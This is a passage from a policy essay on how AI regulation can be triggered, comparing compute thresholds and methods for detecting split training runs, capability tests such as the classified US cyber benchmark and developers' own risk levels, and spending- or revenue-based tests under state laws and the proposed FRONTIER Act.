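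The method first sorts individual workloads. If the customer declares a workload as training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines, meaning how fast they can exchange data. It records a workload that reaches all three limits as training, one that reaches only some as potential training, and one that reaches none as something else.

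The provider or regulator then searches all of a customer's actual and potential training workloads for combinations that could be a single run. It adds up the compute of workloads that followed one another and calculates their combined speed. It also adds up the compute of workloads that ran at the same time, if they exchanged a large amount of data, and then checks combinations of both kinds. If any combination reaches the legal threshold or the speed limit, someone inspects the customer's work.

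The first stage needs a limit much lower than the legal threshold. If the provider only kept records of workloads above 10^26 FLOP, it would discard all three runs by the company in an earlier section, which trains one model in three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging workloads at 10^24 when the legal threshold is 10^26. The provider would then keep all three runs on record, and their total of 1.2 × 10^26 would lead to an inspection. To stay below the first limit, the company would have to split the work into more than 100 pieces, and those might still exceed the speed and bandwidth limits.

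The speed limit also helps when the runs are at different providers. If each run lasts 60 days, a provider that sees only one of them records 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. But it can also see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach 10^26 in 150 days. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to measure speed as well as the total.

Three training runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could produce one model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, or three unrelated models that are each well below that threshold. The records would show the same total in either case, so an inspector would have to find out whether the developer carried the weights over from one run to the next.

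### Where the method could fail

Seferis and Fist base their argument that the method would work on assumptions. They haven't tried it on a cloud provider's records or measured how often it would raise a false alarm. Their title calls detection "likely feasible", which seems fair for an untested design.

False alarms could be common. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a developer below it needs at least three to four years to train a leading model. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a three-year minimum gives a limit of about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which roughly 2,700 H100s can reach at 40 per cent of peak. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, about 270 H100s would be enough. Under the method as written, any customer working at the limit is due for inspection, even if it only runs a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect very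 few customers to be large enough. That expectation is plausible for the American threshold but much less so for the EU's.

The same arithmetic weakens the assumption that there are fewer than ten providers. Perhaps only ten can train a leading model in three months, but many more can rent out 2,700 chips, and a split run needs only part of its compute from each. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, but each extra provider has to keep compatible records and share them.

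Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run would be difficult if the law set its threshold just above current models. Each new generation has usually taken about ten times more compute than the last, so a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to keep each part below the threshold, and would struggle to find that many. This holds for a run ten times above the threshold, but a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 between only two providers. GPT-5 also shows that a new leading model doesn't always take more compute.

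Sharing records is also sensitive because cloud providers compete with one another, and details of a customer's training could reveal its plans. Heim and colleagues mention competition law as another obstacle. Replacing names with identifiers protects customers, but their compute can be added up across providers only if each customer has the same identifier everywhere. Sister companies with different identifiers would look unrelated unless somebody had checked who owned them.

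A regulator can't easily make a foreign cloud provider hand over records, and European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. A developer could also move its work to a country that doesn't take part in the oversight. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could supply advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. They recognise that this could hurt American chipmakers and works only while the United States and its allies control the supply.

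The largest gap is probably in checking developers that own their hardware. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply theirs. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company couldn't avoid them by being its own provider. The company would then be reporting on itself, so they also suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes. Companies that use in-house computing train many of the most advanced models, and a system that works only for rented chips would check them less closely than developers that rent.

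### Training across several sites

Distributed training uses hardware at several sites, which exchange updates to train one model. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as a shortage of electricity at any single site. Dean Ball argues in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that distributed training could defeat rules that apply to each facility separately. He writes that a know-your-customer rule with a compute limit per facility would give anyone who wanted to avoid it "precise instructions for how to do so".

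Ball didn't know whether developers could train a model across data centres owned by different companies or on different types of chip. He thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely.

His argument works against per-facility limits, but distributed training doesn't lower a model's total compute, because the work at every site counts as part of the same run. A developer that ignores its legal duties is harder to find, though, because no single site looks large enough to raise suspicion. Rules can partly address this by adding up connected sites. The American export rule does this, and Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they work together on the same workload, wherever they are.

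Seferis and Fist's method relies on the sites exchanging enough data for someone to notice. They acknowledge that it would fail if developers could train the parts almost independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is still unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the leading models. But if it continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs by their physical footprint.

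In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could undermine a register that relies only on cluster size, though at added cost. He recommends several countermeasures and expects them to work much better together than separately.

Chip tracking would record who buys advanced chips and where they go, so that a regulator could notice a large collection even if its owner spread it over many sites. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments search for chips already sold, using sales records, power consumption and short-notice inspections.

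Rahman would have registers count memory as well as speed. A model and the values used to update it must fit in the chips' memory, so a memory limit restricts the size of model that an unregistered cluster can handle. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring for any cluster that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, so it also covers clusters of slower chips with plenty of memory.

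He also recommends forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Accountants could look for spending on chips, electricity or rented computing that a company's declared work doesn't explain. This evidence doesn't depend on how the developer arranged its hardware, and regulators could start collecting some of it long before chip tracking is in place.

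## Capability tests as triggers for regulation

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must take extra safety measures. A regulator using such a threshold tests the finished model, so it doesn't need to know how many operations went into training or whether the developer split the work. But it needs tests that work, and it has to wait until there is a model to test.

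### Compute, capability and risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give compute, capability and risk thresholds different functions. They would use compute as an initial filter, because developers can measure it early, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. They consider capability a better guide to risk than compute, so they would make capability thresholds the main trigger for safety measures, including a pause in development. A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. They argue that it is in theory the best basis for these decisions, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough.

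Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An equivalent rule for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model can raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds to help decide where capability thresholds should be. Suppose a government will accept at most one extra successful attack per century from people using a model, or 0.01 a year. If 200 people attempt an attack each year, the model may raise each one's chance of success by at most:

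0.01 / 200 = 0.00005

That is one in 20,000. Experts would then judge which test results indicate that much help, and those results would become the capability threshold. If the developer released the weights and 2,000 people could try, the limit would fall to one in 200,000, so the same ability can be acceptable in one setting and not in another.

In practice, the number of attackers and the effect of the model are guesses. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk estimates to inform them. They also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

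### The EU's open-ended test

The AI Act has a capability trigger in addition to its presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The trigger, in Article 51(1), compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. Besides compute and size, they include benchmark results, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. They also include the model's reach, which doesn't measure ability but affects how much harm a given ability can do. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users also counts.

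The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has asked outside researchers to study how to identify high-impact capabilities, and Erben and colleagues wrote the study on compute.

A trigger for a specific dangerous ability has to describe that ability, as the newer American order and developers' own policies are meant to do. Comparing a model with the best models doesn't measure danger, because a model can match them without being dangerous, or trail them and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

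### A classified benchmark in the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Mythos and similar models helped persuade the government to act.

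President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

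Developers that choose to take part let officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention training compute, and it rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Companies may feel less free to decline than the order suggests. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that while officials were still preparing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

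A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to OpenAI, the government has since used it at least once. Sam Altman said the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, before release, and that the company had "of course" taken part although it didn't have to (quoted in NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*).

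That doesn't show whether Astra met the classified threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even reveal who took part. In mid-October, it was still an open question which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Developers' own levels

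The most detailed public descriptions of dangerous abilities come from the companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, an Arabic news report, gives two ways to reach it:

- The model finds unknown flaws in well-defended, real-world critical systems and develops working attacks of every severity, without human help.
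- The model devises and carries out a complete attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI decided that Astra met this definition after expert-led tests. The model broke through a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system.

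Anthropic has separate levels for chemical and biological weapons, one of which, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This line is hard to draw because, although testers can check a software attack by running it, they can't build a new pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work.

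Companies chose these levels voluntarily, but state laws in California, New York and Illinois give them some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The developers still set the thresholds, run most of the tests and have a financial interest in the results.

### Why splitting doesn't help

The main argument for capability triggers is that they measure something much closer to what regulators worry about. A model trained in three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP gets the same test result as one trained in a single run. Distilling a model from a stronger teacher or dividing the training among sister companies doesn't avoid the trigger either. GPT-5, which probably fell below 10^26 FLOP, would have been covered if it had the tested ability.

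This is an advantage over any counting rule, even a carefully written aggregation rule. A capability trigger also keeps working when algorithms improve. If a new method lets a developer reach a dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute, the test still detects the ability, and legislators don't have to change the threshold.

However, developers could look for weaknesses in the test instead. They could submit a model without the tools that customers will later connect to it, or test it briefly and with little inference compute. They could also improve it after the test, so a rule would have to require new tests after substantial changes. The rule would also need another way to determine who must test, because an untested model has no result.

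### Results that come late

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists, which may leave little time to apply regulation before release. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It designated the model as Critical on 1 September and began rolling it out two days later.

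The first warning came 27 days before the rollout, and the formal designation came two days before. If a law had required a 30-day government review after the designation, the rollout could not have started until 1 October. If the review had begun with the first warning, it would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual rollout.

Al Bayan reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August, before the formal decision, because of the early results. But the model already existed by then, so someone could have stolen it, or it could have caused damage during testing. A compute estimate could have triggered security duties before training began.

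A law could reduce the delay by making "cannot rule out" the trigger. This would matter because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One verified attack is enough to show it. To be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, testers would need about 300 failures in a row:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

That calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of what an attacker would try. Developers will need time to prove that a model lacks an ability, but if they have to act only once the ability is proven, they have little reason to test quickly.

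Testing unfinished versions of a model during training would cost more and might still miss an ability that appears only after reinforcement learning, but it would give the regulator weeks or months of extra warning.

### Tests that stop working

Heim and Koessler's objection that test scores go out of date is stronger when the law depends on those scores. Once most new models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can't show which of them is more capable. A regulator would have to keep replacing the test, and every replacement would reopen the argument about where to set the threshold.

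Errors in a benchmark can also make a threshold meaningless. Suppose a law applies to models that score at least 90 per cent, but 15 per cent of the official answers are wrong. A model that gets every question right will score about 85 per cent and fall outside the law. Leaked questions cause the opposite problem, since a weak model trained on the answers can score far above its real ability.

OpenAI's Critical level avoids much of this because it describes what a model can do to real systems and has no pass mark. Software makers keep improving their defences, so the test doesn't run out of hard targets. But it leaves more room for judgement, and two competent teams could disagree about whether a target was well defended or how much a person helped.

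### Abilities that a test misses

A test can easily understate what a model can do, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Post-training and extra inference can both make a model much more capable, so a test that gives a bare model one attempt at each task will miss abilities that a determined user can bring out.

Suppose a model finds a working attack on a system in one of every 100 attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see a failure. Someone who lets it try 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent:

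1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

A company that wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to make extra attempts at a test. This objection is hard to answer while developers test their own models. A law could specify how many attempts, which tools and how much inference compute a test must allow, but those requirements would also need regular updates. Outside testers with enough time and access to the model are a better safeguard, because they have less to gain from a low result.

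Even a good capability test measures only part of the risk. According to Al Bayan, OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, against 59 per cent for the previous model. If those figures are accurate, about a fifth as many attempts succeed. The safeguards change the risk of releasing the model but not its underlying ability, and they would offer much less protection if somebody stole the weights.

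### Criteria that nobody can contest

A developer can work out for itself whether a planned model will exceed 10^26 operations, but not whether it will cross the American cyber threshold. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House won't publish the rest of the framework even though it is unclassified.

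Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the system is only partly voluntary. A company can refuse to hand over its model, but he writes that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

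Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, but open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The group Protect Democracy has criticised the framework, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies over it.

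There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep secret anyway. Publishing the test tasks could also reveal unpatched flaws and let developers train their models on the answers.

But this doesn't justify hiding the threshold itself. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical without publishing the attacks that Astra found. De Mooy points out that American export rules long stated openly which encryption key lengths and hardware speeds they covered, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with classified tests behind a public screen based on compute or capability.

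The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further problem that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and staff, but it would add an independent check without making the tests public.

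### Letting compute decide who must test

A law can use compute estimates first and capability tests second, since the estimates are available early and the tests measure more of what matters. Developers above a compute threshold would have to test their models, and their duties would depend on the results. This design follows from Koessler and colleagues' division of functions, and Heim and Koessler defend a similar one.

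A developer that expects to cross the compute threshold would notify the regulator, protect the weights and agree on a testing plan before training. It would test the model during training and again before release. If the tests found no dangerous ability, most of the remaining duties would end. If they found one, the developer would have to add safeguards suited to that ability or delay the release.

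The table compares this with relying on only one of the two measures. It assumes a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Compute alone | Tests alone | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, harmless | All duties | No duties after testing | Early duties and tests, then few duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, dangerous | All duties | All duties, but late | Early duties, then all the others |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, dangerous | No duties | All duties, if someone tests it | No duties, unless the regulator can order a test |
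| 3 × 10^24 FLOP, harmless | No duties | Cost of testing | No duties |

The third row is the weak point. A developer that splits its runs or uses a more efficient method can still avoid the tests, so the two-step design needs a good aggregation rule as much as a plain compute threshold does. Mistakes in the two steps also add up. If the compute threshold catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and the tests identify 80 per cent of those, the regulator finds 72 per cent:

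0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A lower compute threshold would help, and the design makes one easier to justify because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be tested. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Testing that many in a year seems manageable for a well-staffed agency, though the number would keep rising. The regulator should also be able to order tests for a model below the threshold when there is evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, much as the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold.

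Existing laws contain parts of this design. In the EU, a provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, and can contest its classification with evidence of weaker capabilities. American state laws require a large developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP to follow its own framework, so the company chooses the tests. Executive Order 14409 has no public first step, but the government seems to apply some kind of filter, since Semafor cites a Politico report that officials would vet only top-tier products from American developers.

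The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI wants to go further than the order and has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency. The Decoder notes that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies. A compute filter would limit that effect by exempting small developers, and it would let a company check before training whether its model would count as one of the "most powerful".

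### Thresholds on automated AI research

Testing before release is less useful when the worrying ability is AI research, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before anyone outside has access. The speed-up in research becomes visible only after the company has used the model this way. Available benchmarks mostly test software engineering, which leaves out much of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

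OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level for this, with two indicators. One applies when a model can do AI research better than the best people, and the other when progress from one generation of models to the next has been five times faster for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises both indicators for coming too late. If "several" means six, that period alone contains 30 months of ordinary progress, and the essay estimates that about three years' worth would occur before the trigger. Anthropic used a twofold speed-up instead, and six months at that rate would amount to one year of ordinary progress.

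Google DeepMind has capability levels for automating and for accelerating AI research. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that the company will report reaching either level by the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent. Whether it does depends both on what its models can do and on how strictly it interprets its own definitions.

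Governments now face calls for a public version of these thresholds. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case in August in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*. The paper found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less certainty about how far this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It concluded that governments should start preparing anyway, partly because a later political backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

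*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists measures worth taking even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. A threshold on automated research fits that approach best if crossing it at first triggers only confidential reports and outside checks. The regulator could ask companies how much of their research they have automated and how much faster their models are improving, and learn which figures are reliable before using any to restrict development. A threshold that halted work immediately would need much better measurements than companies now have, and it would give them a strong reason to report low figures.

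## Company size and spending as triggers for regulation

An entity-based trigger applies a law to a company based on features of the company itself, such as its annual revenue or spending on AI research. The regulator has to find out which developers are large enough, but doesn't have to decide which training runs belong to which model. The law's duties can then cover everything those developers do, including work on models below every compute threshold.

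### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for such a trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Their sample wording for a statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could count spending on compute alone.

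They prefer spending partly because they think training compute is becoming a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

They also think compute will become harder to define. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is regulated because the old one was, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, so the same model might be regulated in only one of them.

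A spending test avoids most of these questions. Failed runs, teacher models and synthetic data all cost money, so they count towards the total without anyone having to work out which model they improved.

A company-based trigger can also change the duties that regulation imposes. American regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve medicines one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and rules about individual models would cover neither.

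The law also would not have to define a "new" model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it had found, and file additional reports whenever it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That seems plausible, but a fixed dollar amount also goes out of date. A research budget that doubles every year grows from $250 million to $1 billion in two years.

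Spending isn't simple to measure either. The sample wording covers only work on models with broad abilities, so a company that also builds narrower software has to divide its costs. If it buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for general-purpose research 30 per cent of the time, it could report $900 million or the full $3 billion, depending on the accounting rule, and only the second figure is above the threshold.

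### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a company's revenue should trigger regulation instead. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if the law exempted those start-ups.

They object to cost thresholds mainly because developers increasingly build on one another's work. If one company spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result, it isn't obvious what the second company's model cost. They also discuss a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on about a million worked solutions. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind the model cost close to $1 billion. The lower figure is believable, since at 1,000 tokens per solution, 6ND gives 4.2 × 10^20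 FLOP, or about $300 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Longer solutions would cost more.

This objection applies to thresholds based on a model's cost. It is much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts what each company itself spends in a year, because the company that did the fine-tuning spent only $10 million.

Appenzeller and Perault also estimate that up to 90 per cent of the true cost of a model comes before the final run. A start-up could therefore pass a $100 million cost threshold while still small in most other ways. They argue that high revenue shows that a company has succeeded in the market and can afford lawyers and auditors. They warn that a low threshold, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would defeat the purpose. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal set at $100 billion, which would probably exempt every developer whose main business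 is AI.

These are good reasons to spare small firms expensive paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Someone could steal a model's weights, or the model could cause damage in testing, before the company has sold anything. A company that has raised billions from investors can also pay auditors even if it has no revenue.

### Revenue tests in state law

California, New York and Illinois already combine a compute test with a revenue test. Their heavier duties, which in Illinois include a yearly audit, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue affects how much a frontier developer has to do, but only compute determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a dozen models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each therefore has no duties under any of the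 three laws, because none of its models reaches the compute threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a spending test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, having released a discussion draft in June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

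The July bill has three tiers, all limited to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The two upper tiers also have financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
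| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, as in Illinois. In the continuing assessment, the licensed body judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

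The revenue figure for large developers is low, at less than $17 million a year, so the spending test will usually matter more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that this can be a tenth of the full development cost, which would make the total $700 million. A developer with one such model could therefore stay in the lowest tier.

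It would still face penalties there. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer, with each day counted separately. New York's section on violations, by contrast, penalizes only large frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act ties regulation to individual models more than Ball and Ramakrishnan would. Even a very large developer's framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer could leave out a model like GPT-5, which used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency. Such gains are one of the main reasons to lower a compute threshold, but the official could only raise the thresholds.

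The bill hasn't passed either chamber. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte.

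The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that similar language in the June draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, along with their $500 million revenue test. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

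Democrats will take control of the committee in January 2027 (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends that month, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three kinds of developer

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends $6 billion a year on AI research and divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three subsidiaries. A test based only on revenue or research spending still covers the company, because splitting the run reduces neither figure. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act are less certain to cover it. Their compute tests come first, and they apparently don't add up affiliates' compute, although they do add up affiliates' money. If no subsidiary counts as having trained a frontier model, the financial tests never apply.

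A well-funded laboratory presents the opposite problem. Suppose it spends $1.5 billion a year, earns $10 million, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers it. Under the state laws, it has only the lighter duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it stays in the lowest tier. Its spending over 36 months is $4.5 billion, far above the $1 billion needed, but its revenue is only $30 million, since money from investors doesn't normally count.

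If the laboratory's sales doubled to $20 million a year, it would pass $50 million over 36 months and count as a large developer. Under a $500 million annual test, it would need 25 times those sales. The bill's lower revenue threshold is therefore an improvement, although a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research could still stay below it.

The hardest case is a foreign developer that gives its models away. Suppose it earns $40 million a year, spends $300 million, and releases the weights of a highly capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It stays below the American compute threshold, the states' $500 million revenue line and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, its $120 million of revenue over 36 months meets the revenue test for large developers, but its $900 million of spending falls short of the $1 billion needed. The EU's presumption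 has no revenue test, so it would apply if the developer put the model on the market there. Lower wages or cheaper electricity could also let a foreign developer do the same research for less, and American officials would find its accounts hard to check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of gap a more serious objection than evasion. Dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leaders, and there could then be too many developers to supervise. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need supervision.

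### Splitting the company

Under a spending test, a developer has no reason to split a run, but it does have a reason to split the company. If a developer that spends $1.6 billion a year moves half the work into a new subsidiary, each company spends $800 million, which is below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. An affiliate rule solves this by adding together the spending of companies under common control.

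The FRONTIER Act has such a rule, but its wording is too narrow. It defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A parent that owns its AI laboratory directly uses no intermediary, so the bill, read literally, would leave the parent's revenue and spending out of the laboratory's total. This is probably a drafting mistake, since such definitions usually cover both direct and indirect control, and a few extra words would fix it.

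A full spin-off is harder to deal with. If the developer gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders, the same people own both companies at first, but no single owner may control both. The new company also has no spending history, so it could take up to three years to reach $1 billion under the bill. The bill's emergency orders, which can suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, bind a developer's successors as well as its affiliates, but the size tests don't mention successors. Counting the earlier spending of any business that a new company takes over would close this gap.

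In a joint venture, several companies may share the work without any of them having control. Suppose three companies each own a third of a venture, and the venture and its owners each spend $900 million a year. Together they spend $3.6 billion, but none reaches $1 billion alone. A law could define control more broadly, as American banking law does by treating 25 per cent of a class of voting shares as control. Under that definition, each owner would have to add the venture's $900 million to its own, for a total of $1.8 billion.

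A company that contracts out its training might fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer. Suppose a rich company pays an independent laboratory to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The payment counts as the company's AI spending under the Act, but the laboratory did the training, so perhaps neither meets all the tests for a large developer. A court might decide that the company trained the model through its contractor. The bill could remove this uncertainty by treating whoever commissions a model as having trained it, much as the EU's guidelines treat a company as the provider if it has a model developed and then markets it.

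Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about evasion. Courts can already ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners in some cases of abuse, and labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer. They also expect sham arrangements to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. This seems right for a subsidiary that exists only on paper, but it is less reassuring for joint ventures and research contracts, which companies have many legitimate reasons to use.

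### Requiring every test or any one

A law that uses several tests can require a developer to meet all of them or only one. Suppose that, out of ten developers, six cross a compute threshold, five cross a spending threshold and four cross both. A rule that joins the tests with "and" covers four developers. A rule that joins them with "or" covers seven:

6 + 5 − 4 = 7

The table shows how different triggers apply to the three developers described above. For the American laws and the bill, it shows whether each developer would have the heavier duties.

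| Trigger | Large company that splits its run among subsidiaries | Laboratory with little revenue | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | No | No |
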